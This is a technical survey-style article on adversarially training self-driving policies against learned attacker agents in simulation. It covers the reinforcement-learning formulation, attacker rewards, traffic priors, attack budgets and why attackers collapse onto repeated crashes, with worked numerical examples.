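# Adversarial training of driving policies against learned attackers, and how the attacker's design decides whether the vehicle improves

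## What a learned attacker is and how the training loop works

Adversarial training of a driving policy prepares a self-driving car for danger by giving it an opponent in simulation. The driving policy is the learned function that turns what the vehicle observes into steering and acceleration. The opponent, or attacker, is a second learned agent that usually controls another road user and earns reward when the driving policy fails. Once the attacker has learned to cause failures, developers retrain the driving policy in the situations the attacker creates. Papers also call the vehicle under attack the victim, the ego vehicle or the defender.

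*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) describes a typical case at a T-junction in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. Two self-driving cars had learned from camera images to drive straight across the junction, and in 50 test episodes they never hit another car. Sharif and Marijan then added a third car, the attacker, which had to turn left through the same junction. They trained it against one of the two cars while keeping that car's policy fixed. With the trained attacker at the junction, both cars began to hit it and each other. The two cars then resumed training with the attacker still there, to learn to cope with it.

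### Too few dangerous moments

Almost nothing happens in most driving data, so it is hard for a developer to avoid all this by collecting more. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of logs at the driverless-car company Waymo for unusual situations, such as cut-ins, debris on the road and complicated intersections. Their automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted roughly 30% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the total. Some of the categories, such as construction zones and special vehicles, are odd rather than dangerous, so the share of near-crashes is presumably smaller still.

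Liu and Feng (2024) show in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rarity also degrades the learning signal. A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program uses a batch of samples to estimate the direction in which to shift the network's parameters (the gradient), then shifts them slightly. If only the safety-critical samples carry information about handling danger, the other samples contribute nothing to the estimate on average but add noise to it.

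Liu and Feng define the rarity of critical events as $r = -\log_{10} P(\text{critical})$. They compare the ordinary gradient estimate with one that sets the contribution of every uncritical sample to zero. Both estimates have the same average, but the variance of the ordinary one is at least $10^r$ times as large. With one critical sample in a million, $r$ is 6 and the factor is a million. To prove this, they assume that the contributions of uncritical samples cancel out exactly and that critical and uncritical samples typically have gradients of the same size. They expect the second assumption to hold only approximately, and mainly early in training.

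As a car gets safer, it has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. This scarcity also affects testing. Liu and Feng estimate that evaluating a vehicle's safety in natural traffic takes hundreds of millions of miles. One remedy they discuss is to generate critical scenarios artificially, which a learned attacker can do.

### How a driving policy learns

Most driving policies in this field learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, written $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms for driving. A state $s_t$ in $\mathcal{S}$ contains the motion of the vehicle and its neighbours and the layout of the road, and an action $a_t$ in $\mathcal{A}$ is a choice of acceleration and steering. The transition function $P(s_{t+1}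 \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state. The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ increases with progress along the route and decreases for collisions and leaving the road. The discount factor $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the neural network. Training looks for the parameters with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

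$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is short for the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step of the episode.

The value function is the return the policy can expect from a given state onward:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

The advantage tells how much better an action turns out than the policy's average from the same state. A simple estimate compares the value before the action with the reward and the value after it:

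$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

For example, suppose a car approaches a junction in a state with a value of 5. It brakes, receives a reward of 0 on that step, and arrives in a state with a value of 6. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the advantage of braking is $0 + 0.99 \times 6 - 5 = 0.94$. Because the advantage is positive, training should make braking more likely in the first state.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used method for making that adjustment, and many papers use it for the vehicle, the attacker or both. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from a ratio, $\rho_t(\theta)$: the probability that the updated policy gives to an action, divided by the probability that the policy gave it before the update. They then maximise

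$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta), 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Clipping removes any gain from using a single batch to move the ratio more than $\epsilon$ away from 1. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy at 0 and the best result at 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty.

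### The game between vehicle and attacker

With an attacker on the road, the next state depends on two decisions. The model for this is a two-player Markov game, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}^V, \mathcal{A}^A, P, r^V, r^A, \gamma)$, in which the vehicle $V$ and the attacker $A$ each have their own actions and their own reward, and the transition function becomes $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^V_t, a^A_t)$. In a zero-sum game the attacker gains exactly what the vehicle loses, so $r^A = -r^V$. If $\theta$ stands for the vehicle's parameters and $\psi$ for the attacker's, the aim of training is

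$$\max_\theta \min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r^V(s_t, a^V_t, a^A_t)\right]$$

The inner minimum is the lowest return the attacker can force on a given driving policy. The outer maximum selects the driving policy for which that lowest return is highest. Mei and colleagues state the objective in this form, as does *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which also restricts $\psi$ to physically plausible behaviour.

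Driving fits the zero-sum model imperfectly. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that vehicles on a road are not full competitors, and they penalize their attacker one point if it crashes alone. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) raise a deeper objection in *Adversarial Policies*. They experimented only with competitive games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task such as driving. Every driver relies on others to behave within some limits, and a road user who ignores those limits can cause a crash with a faultless driver. A vehicle may therefore learn little from the worst case over all possible attackers. The min-max objective is best treated as a template that each method restricts or relaxes.

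### The loop, step by step

Solving the min-max problem directly is rarely practical because episodes are long and simulators usually don't let a training program compute gradients through the physics. The usual workaround is to train one player at a time and freeze the other, meaning its parameters stay fixed.

1. Train the vehicle in ordinary traffic. The other road users repeat recorded movements or follow simple rules. Srinivasan and colleagues, who worked with a simulated four-lane highway, used a formula that sets each car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Sharif and Marijan trained their two cars for 610 episodes, or 300,672 simulation steps. The vehicle should come out of this step a competent driver, because an attacker learns little from a car that crashes unaided.

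2. Freeze the vehicle.

3. Train the attacker against the frozen vehicle. Its reward rises when the vehicle fails. Sharif and Marijan needed 101 episodes for this (57,728 steps), about a fifth of what the cars' own training had taken.

4. Freeze the attacker, normally once its reward has stopped improving.

5. Retrain the vehicle. Its parameters are free to change again, and the frozen attacker is now part of the traffic. The original reward for safe progress still applies. This took Sharif and Marijan 306 episodes (133,888 steps).

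6. Test the retrained vehicle against the version from step 1. Srinivasan and colleagues averaged 100 runs among attackers, and found that the retrained policy earned more reward and lasted longer before an episode ended.

After the test, the developer can stop or return to step 2 with the improved vehicle. Sharif and Marijan made a single pass, as did Srinivasan and colleagues. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) describes repeatedly alternating between the attacker and a car making an unprotected left turn (across oncoming traffic without a green arrow), to keep the car from overfitting to one fixed pattern of attack.

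### Why a frozen vehicle is part of the attacker's environment

Freezing does more than save computation. It turns a game between two learners into an ordinary learning problem for one. Gleave and colleagues set this out formally. If the driving policy $\pi_V$ does not change, its response to any state follows a fixed rule, possibly with some chance in it. That rule can go inside the transition function:

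$$P_A(s' \mid s, a^A) = \sum_{a^V} \pi_V(a^V \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a^V, a^A)$$

The vehicle's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. This leaves a Markov decision process in which the attacker is the only player and the vehicle is part of the environment, like the road surface. Any standard reinforcement learning method, such as PPO, can then train the attacker. The attacker only needs to act, observe how the vehicle responds, and collect its reward, so it doesn't need access to the driving policy's internals. If the vehicle were learning at the same time, $P_A$ would change from one update to the next, and what the attacker had learned earlier might no longer be true.

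The assumption of a fixed policy is also realistic for a vehicle in service. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

The drawback is that the attacker learns to beat one particular policy. Gleave and colleagues showed this with simulated humanoid robots, in a game where a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of episodes. A learned attacker won 86% without ever standing up, because seeing its contorted body on the ground disrupted the runner's policy. The attacker had trained for 20 million steps, against at least 680 million for the runner. An attacker can thus be very effective after little training while being useless at the game itself, and its trick may not work once the other policy changes.

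The same reasoning applies in step 5 with the roles reversed. The frozen attacker is now part of the vehicle's environment, so the vehicle learns to handle that attacker, which does not necessarily make it drive more safely.

### Where the method came from

The alternating scheme goes back to robotics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted control policies that would still work when moved from a simulator to the real world, where masses and friction differ from the simulated values. They borrowed from control theory the idea that an error in the model of the world has the same effect as an extra force acting on the robot, so a policy that withstands the worst such forces should also withstand modelling errors. They trained a second agent to push the robot at chosen points, such as the feet of a two-legged walker, and gave it the negative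 of the robot's reward.

Pinto and colleagues' algorithm starts both players from random parameters. It trains the robot's policy for a number of iterations with the adversary fixed, then trains the adversary with the robot fixed, and repeats. They let the adversary learn because the robot could overfit to the particular pushes of an adversary that never changed. They also warned that very large forces made learning unstable, and that an adversary with unreasonable power can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

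The experiments covered five simulated control tasks (an inverted pendulum, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and two running robots), with 50 trained policies for each. On every task but the pendulum, which was too easy to separate the methods, the policies trained with an adversary had a higher average reward than the baseline, even in tests without disturbances. The results for the best single policies were less consistent. The best adversarially trained policy scored higher than the best baseline policy on the walker, one of the running robots (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower on the hopper (3,590 against 3,614). When Pinto and colleagues changed the robots' mass or the friction of the ground, the adversarially trained policies generally held up better. The experiments did not test transfer to real machines, which had motivated the work.

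The scheme is still in use. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to small uncrewed aircraft using PPO, and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* cites it as the inspiration for its training loop. However, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reviews later findings that the training can be unstable and can struggle to converge, even on simple linear problems. It also criticizes the original objective for having no explicit model of risk, and so no protection against rare catastrophes.

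### From a successful attack to a better driver

In the T-junction experiment, Sharif and Marijan trained two attackers, rewarding both for progress and speed. One also earned a large reward for collisions, while the other earned nothing for collisions but a small reward for leaving its lane or the road. The researchers then retrained the driving policy against each attacker in a separate round.

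Against the erratic attacker, retraining reduced the two cars' rates of collision with other cars, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.55 and 0.40 to 0.08 and 0.07. Against the collision-seeking attacker, the rates rose from 0.19 and 0.10 to 0.26 and 0.39, although the first collision came later in the episode. Sharif and Marijan explain that this attacker rammed the cars deliberately and that the cars could seldom recover, so they had little chance to learn avoidance. Although it was built to cause collisions, it also caused fewer than the erratic attacker before retraining. The evidence is thin, because the study covered one junction and 50 test episodes and did not test the retrained cars in traffic without an attacker.

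Later work also suggests that a successful attack may not improve the vehicle. Mei and colleagues observe that when a crash is unavoidable, the vehicle receives a large penalty whatever it does, so no action has an advantage over another. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024) report in *VCAT* that attackers tend to keep exploiting weaknesses they have already found, which helps the vehicle little. A high crash rate during the attack is therefore weak evidence that the training loop is working.

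## Choosing what the attacker controls and what it is rewarded for

The two attackers at the T-junction drove the same car and differed only in their reward, yet one made the driving policy better at avoiding other cars and the other made it worse. Besides the reward, a developer has to choose what the attacker controls and what limits it must obey. These choices determine which dangers the vehicle meets during retraining, and therefore which ones it can learn to handle.

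### What the attacker controls

In many studies the attacker drives another car. Sharif and Marijan's attacker received a small colour image from its own front camera at each time step and picked one of nine driving commands. The attacker in Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden's *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020) had less freedom. It set only the acceleration of a car driving ahead of the vehicle on a straight highway. An attacker that drives a car acts at every step, so it can respond when the vehicle tries to escape. The vehicle therefore practises against an opponent that adapts, but only in the manoeuvres that opponent can make. From a lead car that cannot steer, it can learn braking and following distance, but not how to handle cut-ins or crossing traffic.

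The attacker can also choose a whole path before the episode begins. *CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training; Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from a recorded traffic scene and uses a motion predictor, a network trained on human driving, to generate 32 paths that another car might take. It picks one, and the other car follows it whatever the vehicle does. This is fast and works in complicated real scenes. But because the other car never reacts, the vehicle can learn to get out of its way without learning to deal with a driver who changes course in response.

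A third kind of attacker falsifies what the vehicle perceives and leaves the traffic alone. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, the attacker adds small errors to the 26 numbers the driving policy receives, which describe the vehicle's own motion and the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles. Retraining can teach the vehicle to tolerate bad sensor readings, but it gets no practice with reckless drivers because the surrounding cars still drive normally. Computing the most harmful errors also requires access to the driving policy's gradients.

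*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) instead uses an attacker that alters the vehicle's own steering and acceleration by up to 20% of the maximum, on an otherwise empty road. This prepares the vehicle for imprecise controls, but not for other road users.

### Rewarding a crash, a near miss or any loss

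The simplest reward is 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else. It matches what the developer is looking for, but it is sparse. Until the first crash, every episode earns 0, so the attacker has nothing to learn from.

A dense reward gives feedback at every step. Kuutti and colleagues based theirs on time headway $t_h$, the gap between the two cars divided by the speed of the one behind:

$$r^A = \min\left(\frac{1}{t_h},\; 100\right)$$

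At 30 m/s with a gap of 60 metres, the headway is 2 seconds and the attacker earns a reward of 0.5. If the gap shrinks to 15 metres, it earns 2. The attacker can therefore improve long before it causes a crash. Even so, against a vehicle that had learned by imitating an expert driver, the attacker needed between 245 and 1,031 episodes on average to cause the first crash, depending on the speeds it was allowed.

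The imitation-trained vehicle and a second one trained by reinforcement learning had each passed ten hours of hand-designed driving tests without a collision. Over 100,000 episodes in total, the attackers caused 11,227 collisions with the first vehicle and 16 with the second. The first vehicle's flaw was that it kept accelerating whenever the headway was above its 2-second target, even if the car ahead was braking and the gap was closing fast.

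Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, used the same reward to retrain the imitation-trained vehicle and reduced its collisions with new attackers by up to 90.25%. They found that competition alone made the vehicle either overcautious or unable to cope with ordinary traffic, so they also penalised it for departing from its original behaviour. But headway is a narrow measure of danger, and rewarding it gives an attacker no incentive to find sideways collisions or cars crossing the vehicle's path. Cai and colleagues use a more general signal, an estimate of the vehicle's own value function.

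The third option is to reward the attacker for anything that lowers the vehicle's reward, which makes the game zero-sum. When Ma and colleagues tried this, some vehicles became too cautious, and some never recovered from failures early in training. The attacker also tended to apply the largest disturbance all the time, and the vehicle overfitted to it.

They then gave the attacker a bonus for keeping each disturbance below the maximum. A weak vehicle fails under almost any disturbance, so at first the attacker does best by using small ones and collecting the bonus. Once the vehicle can cope with small disturbances, the attacker has to give up some of the bonus to do harm. The bonus helped, but it did well throughout only when combined with a training method in which each player learns against the other's average past behaviour. Most of the other adversarially trained policies were less safe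 and less efficient than the ordinary baseline when the simulated car's dynamics changed.

Researchers disagree about whether the attacker should be rewarded only for causing crashes. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that it should. A vehicle's reward usually covers speed and comfort as well as safety, so a zero-sum attacker, which gains whatever the vehicle loses, may learn to make the ride slow or jerky instead of causing crashes.

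The reward in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, a later paper from the same group, shows how this could happen. At each step the vehicle receives its speed divided by 15 m/s, minus 1 if it crashes. Over a 30-step episode at 12 m/s, it receives 0.8 a step, or 24 in total. An attacker that halves its speed throughout reduces that total by 12. If a crash ends the episode, a crash at step 20 reduces the total by 9, which is the penalty of 1 plus the 8 the vehicle would have received over the remaining ten steps. Ignoring discounting, the zero-sum attacker does better here by slowing the car down than by crashing it.

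*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* instead sets the attacker's reward to the negative of the vehicle's whole return, because an attacker rewarded only for collisions misses other failures, such as leaving the road. Both arguments are sound, and the choice between them depends largely on how the vehicle's reward weights its parts. If the crash penalty were 50 instead of 1, the zero-sum attacker in the example would try to cause the crash.

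### The T-junction attackers in full

Sharif and Marijan gave both attackers a bonus of 0.05 for leaving the lane or the road, and gave the collision-seeking attacker a bonus of 5 for hitting a car or another object. The erratic attacker learned to cross the junction strangely, often off the road, and this unfamiliar sight was enough to disrupt both driving policies.

The table lists the results as car 1 / car 2. The first three rows are average error rates on a scale from 0 to 1.

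| | No attacker | Collision-seeking, before retraining | Collision-seeking, after | Erratic, before retraining | Erratic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with cars | 0 / 0 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.26 / 0.39 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.08 / 0.07 |
| Collisions with other objects | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0 / 0.15 | 0 / 0.19 | 0.65 / 0.28 | 0 / 0.06 |
| Driving off the road or out of lane | 0.09 / 0.28 | 0.16 / 0.38 | 0.04 / 0.21 | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.04 / 0.17 |
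| Seconds to first collision | – | 59.7 / 28.0 | 92.1 / 113.5 | 13.8 / 14.5 | 15.2 / 14.2 |

Sharif and Marijan explain the better result by saying that the erratic attacker kept enough distance for the cars to practise avoiding a collision. Two details weaken the comparison. The collision-seeking attacker may have needed longer training, because its reward was still fluctuating at the end, while the erratic attacker's had settled about halfway through. Episodes with the collision-seeking attacker also stopped early after a collision, which hid some of the later errors.

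Lane-keeping improved after both kinds of retraining and became better than it had been with no attacker present. The attackers may have had little to do with this, because retraining also gave the cars more practice, and the study had no comparison group that trained for the same time in ordinary traffic.

### Giving the attacker a journey of its own

Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had already addressed the problem of ramming. If attackers earn reward only when the tested car fails, they all try to drive into it, and the developer learns nothing useful about the driving software. Wachi therefore gave each attacker its own reasons to drive well. Attacker $i$ receives

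$$r_i = \hat{r}_i + \alpha\,\bar{r}_i$$

where $\hat{r}_i$ is a personal reward for keeping to its route and arriving quickly, $\bar{r}_i$ is a reward for the tested car's failure, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. An attacker that rams the car loses personal reward.

The tested car followed fixed rules on a two-lane coastal road in AirSim, a 3D simulator. It failed if it had an accident or arrived very late. The attackers found out only at the end of an episode whether it had failed, so Wachi added three techniques to help them learn:

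- After a failure, the program divides one unit of reward among the attacker's actions in that episode. Actions taken close to the tested car receive more, with a weight that shrinks exponentially with distance.
- It reruns the episode with each attacker alone, and then if necessary with pairs, to find out which attackers contributed to the failure. Only those receive the reward.
- It stores successful and failed episodes separately and samples from both, so that the rare failures do not get lost among the successes.

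In 1,000 test episodes with one other car, the tested car failed 3.4% of the time when an ordinary driver drove the other car. A pure attacker raised this to 98.0% but also failed in 98.0% of episodes itself. Adding the personal reward without the three techniques made the attacker behave well, but the tested car then failed in only 5.4% of episodes. Dividing the reward by distance raised this to 42.3%, identifying contributors then raised it to 65.6%, and separate storage raised it to 78.1%. The final attacker failed 2.8% of the time, about as often as the ordinary driver. In one episode, the tested car hit a rock without the attacker hitting anything.

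This is good evidence that a sparse reward can work if the training program distributes it sensibly. It is weaker evidence that the attacks were natural, because a driver can behave dangerously and escape unharmed. The personal reward also discourages attacks in which the attacking driver crashes too, as a drunk or distracted driver might, so a vehicle retrained against these attackers would seldom face such attacks. Wachi did not retrain the tested car, so the study cannot show whether training against the attacks makes a vehicle safer.

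### Traffic rules as a limit

Another way to exclude pointless crashes is to consider who was at fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) studied a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The attacker controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. It received a large penalty if an episode ended without a crash, and a small one for improbable actions. The large penalty grew with the distance left between the car and the pedestrian.

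With this reward, the car did nothing wrong in the most common crashes. In one, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side.

Corso and colleagues then added Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The rules specify a minimum safe distance for any pair of speeds and how each party must respond when the distance falls below it, for example by braking at a certain rate. A crash now counted only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the time steps. In most of the crashes found this way, the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the episode. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it.

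The study tested a car without retraining it. In retraining, an attacker with this limit would focus training on the car's own mistakes and leave out crashes that other people cause. A careful driver could still prevent some of those crashes, so rules about fault cannot be used to decide whether a crash was avoidable.

### A traffic prior: how CAT chooses an attack

CAT limits its attacker by comparing each possible attack with how people normally drive. Zhang and colleagues begin with the min-max game and simplify the attacker's half. They assume that the vehicle always heads for its destination, that it earns reward for distance covered and loses reward for a collision, and that a collision ends the episode. Under these assumptions, the vehicle's return is lowest when it crashes, so the attacker looks for the other car's most probable path given that a crash happens.

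Let $X$ be the map and the first second of recorded traffic, $Y^A$ the other car's path over the next eight seconds, $Y^V$ the vehicle's path, and $C$ a crash between them. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(Y^V, Y^A \mid C, X) = \frac{P(C \mid Y^V, Y^A, X)\; P(Y^V, Y^A \mid X)}{P(C \mid X)}$$

The denominator is the same for every path, so it can go. Whether the cars crash depends only on their two paths, so $X$ drops out of the first factor. The second factor splits into the probability of the other car's path and the probability of the vehicle's path in response. Summing over the vehicle's possible paths gives each candidate attack a score:

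$$\text{score}(Y^A) = \underbrace{P(Y^A \mid X)}_{\text{traffic prior}} \; \sum_{Y^V} \underbrace{P(Y^V \mid Y^A, X)}_{\text{vehicle's response}} \; \underbrace{P(C \mid Y^V, Y^A)}_{\text{crash likelihood}}$$

The motion predictor supplies the traffic prior. Zhang and colleagues assume that the vehicle reacts to the other car but the other car does not react to the vehicle, which lets them use an ordinary forecast of the other car. The program models the vehicle's response using its last five drives through the same scene, weighted by their probability under the vehicle's policy. If the outlines of the two cars first overlap at time step $k$, the crash likelihood is $0.99^k$, which decreases with $k$ because forecasts become less certain with time. If the outlines never overlap, the likelihood is zero.

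In this invented example, there are three candidate paths and only two recent drives. The vehicle kept its speed in the first drive, which has weight 0.7, and slowed down early in the second, which has weight 0.3.

| Other car's path | Traffic prior | If the vehicle keeps its speed | If the vehicle slows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.70 | no crash | no crash | 0 |
| Cuts in | 0.25 | crash at step 30 | no crash | 0.129 |
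| Swerves hard | 0.05 | crash at step 10 | crash at step 12 | 0.045 |

Cutting in scores $0.25 \times 0.7 \times 0.99^{30} = 0.129$, and swerving scores $0.05 \times (0.7 \times 0.99^{10} + 0.3 \times 0.99^{12}) = 0.045$. Although the swerve would hit the vehicle in both cases, the program chooses the cut-in because people cut in far more often than they swerve.

Now suppose the vehicle learns from this and slows down early most of the time, so that the weights become 0.1 and 0.9. The cut-in's score falls to 0.018 while the swerve's stays at 0.044, so the attacker chooses the swerve. As the vehicle improves, the attack shifts to behaviour that is rarer and harder to escape.

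In the derivation, the vehicle responds to each candidate path, but the program takes a shortcut and uses the same responses, taken from earlier drives, for every candidate. It therefore selects an attack without accounting for whether the vehicle would have braked for the swerve in the example.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the attacks on 100 scenes, using a driving policy already trained by reinforcement learning. CAT caused a crash in 69% of the scenes and took 3.3 seconds per scene. STRIVE, an earlier method that searches for dangerous traffic by gradient-based optimisation, caused a crash in 66% and took about 153 seconds per scene, which is too slow for use inside a training loop.

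They then trained policies from scratch on 400 scenes and tested them on the other 100. Training on log replay, in which other cars repeat their recorded movements, gave a crash rate of 19.9% in recorded traffic and 43.3% under CAT's attacks. Training with CAT lowered these rates to 13.4% and 28.2%. Generating the attacks once, before training, lowered them less, to 17.2% and 37.0%. Attacks from a hand-written rule came closer to CAT, at 15.6% and 30.3%, but made the vehicle overly cautious. It completed 62% of its route in recorded traffic, compared with 72% after training with CAT and 73% after training on log replay.

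The result in recorded traffic is more convincing because the other test used the same attack generator as the training. In 2023 this was strong evidence that attacks generated during training could make a vehicle safer without making it overly cautious. CAT has since become a baseline for newer methods. Mei and colleagues, for example, report better final policies when they restrict the attacks to solvable scenarios.

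CAT trains the driving policy against a limited range of attacks, with one attacking vehicle per scene and no pedestrians or cyclists. It also looks only for collisions, on the assumption that a crash is the worst outcome for the vehicle. That assumption doesn't fit the reward in the experiments very well, because the simulator's default reward deducts 1 for a collision and 10 for leaving the road. An attacker that minimised the actual return might therefore try to force the vehicle off the road.

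The traffic prior does not guarantee plausible driving either. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* that methods of this type can produce cars that spin in place or make impossible turns to reach the vehicle. When they train their own generator, they rank any path that stays on the road above any path that leaves it, however dangerous the off-road path is.

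### A budget of attacks: CARRL

An attacker that falsifies observations can usually do so at every time step. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* argues that this is unrealistic because danger on the road is concentrated in a few moments. A vehicle under constant attack never sees clean data, so it learns to drive as if its sensors were always wrong. If the game is also zero-sum, the attacker may direct much of its attack at slowing the car down. The paper's method, criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL), rewards the attacker only for safety-critical failures such as collisions and lets it act in at most 5 of an episode's 30 steps. Fan and colleagues had earlier used a collision-only reward without limiting how many steps the attacker could act in.

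At each step, CARRL's attacker receives the true state of the traffic, the acceleration the vehicle is about to choose, and the number of attacks it has left. It then chooses whether to attack now ($x_t = 1$) or wait ($x_t = 0$), and which acceleration $u_t$ it will try to make the vehicle choose. If it attacks, a search of 50 small steps looks for errors in the vehicle's observations that bring the vehicle's action as close as possible to $u_t$, with each error kept within a fixed bound. For instance, the attacker might wait until the vehicle is about to turn across the path of an oncoming car and then make it accelerate.

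The attacker learns by PPO, with one change. When it waits, its choice of $u_t$ has no effect, and ordinary PPO would still credit or blame that choice for what happened next. CARRL trains the two decisions separately and counts the second only when an attack took place:

$$J = J^{x} + x_t\, J^{u}$$

The attacker can then learn when to attack without the steps on which it waited adding noise to its choice of target. Half of each training batch for the vehicle comes from attacked steps, which would otherwise be scarce, and the vehicle is penalised if false observations change its behaviour too much.

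The test was an unprotected left turn in the traffic simulator SUMO, where the vehicle controlled only its acceleration. Without attacks, the CARRL vehicle never crashed. Under attacks with error bounds of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, it crashed in 3.7%, 4.4% and 38.7% of episodes. The best of six comparison methods, a reinforcement learner with a safety constraint, crashed in 31.8%, 50.5% and 61.3%. The gap is large, but only CARRL had trained against this kind of attacker. The CARRL vehicle was also slower, averaging 11.0 m/s without attacks, compared with 13.0 m/s for plain PPO, which did not crash in that setting either.

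Comparing CARRL with a version trained under constant attack isolates the effect of the budget. The version without a budget crashed more often both in clean traffic and under budgeted attacks. Under constant attack, the vehicle trained with the budget had a 26.8% lower collision rate but also a 6.5% lower success rate. If these are percentage points, as the paper's other differences are, the share of episodes in which it neither crashed nor completed the turn was about 33 points higher. Training with the budget seems to have taught the vehicle to hold back under constant attack more than to get through.

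## Why attackers repeat the same crash, and how to detect it

An attacker can cause the same crash in every episode even when a traffic prior excludes unnatural attacks and a budget excludes constant ones. This repeated exploitation, which many papers call mode collapse, results from how the attacker learns.

### How one manoeuvre crowds out the others

Suppose an attacker chooses one of three manoeuvres at the start of each episode. The vehicle, whose policy is frozen, crashes in 80% of episodes with a cut-in, 60% with sudden braking and none with steady driving, so it has two weaknesses. Before training, the attacker chooses the cut-in with probability 0.10, sudden braking with 0.01 and steady driving with 0.89.

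The attacker has one parameter $\theta_a$ for each manoeuvre $a$, and the softmax function turns these parameters into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse the exact policy-gradient update for a problem of this kind:

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta\,\pi(a)\left(R(a) - \bar{R}\right), \qquad \bar{R} = \sum_b \pi(b)\,R(b)$$

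Here $R(a)$ is the crash rate of manoeuvre $a$, $\bar{R}$ is the attacker's current average crash rate, and $\eta$ is the step size. The update is exact because it uses the true crash rates rather than estimates from sampled episodes. The difference in brackets is the advantage. The factor $\pi(a)$ in front of it causes the repetition, because a manoeuvre that the attacker seldom chooses gets only a small update, however high its crash rate.

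At the start, the average crash rate is $0.10 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 0.6 = 0.086$. With $\eta = 1$, the first update raises the cut-in's parameter by $0.10 \times (0.8 - 0.086) = 0.0714$ and that of sudden braking by $0.01 \times (0.6 - 0.086) = 0.0051$. Sudden braking has 72% of the cut-in's advantage but gets an update only a fourteenth as large. Repeating the calculation gives these probabilities:

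| Updates | Cut-in | Sudden braking | Steady driving | Average crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0100 | 0.890 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.223 | 0.0144 | 0.763 | 0.187 |
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.0173 | 0.370 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.924 | 0.0089 | 0.067 | 0.745 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0027 | 0.007 | 0.794 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0.799 |

The probability that the attacker chooses sudden braking rises slightly at first, as steady driving becomes less likely, and peaks just below 0.018 after nine updates. After twelve updates the average crash rate is above 0.6, which is higher than the rate for sudden braking, so further updates lower sudden braking's parameter. Sudden braking still causes a crash in 60% of the episodes in which the attacker tries it, but the attacker now tries it about once in 1,700 episodes.

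When an attacker repeats the same crash, the optimisation has worked correctly. If its reward counts only crashes, the best policy is to cut in every time. Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that the attacker's training update always converges to the best action, so more training makes the repetition worse.

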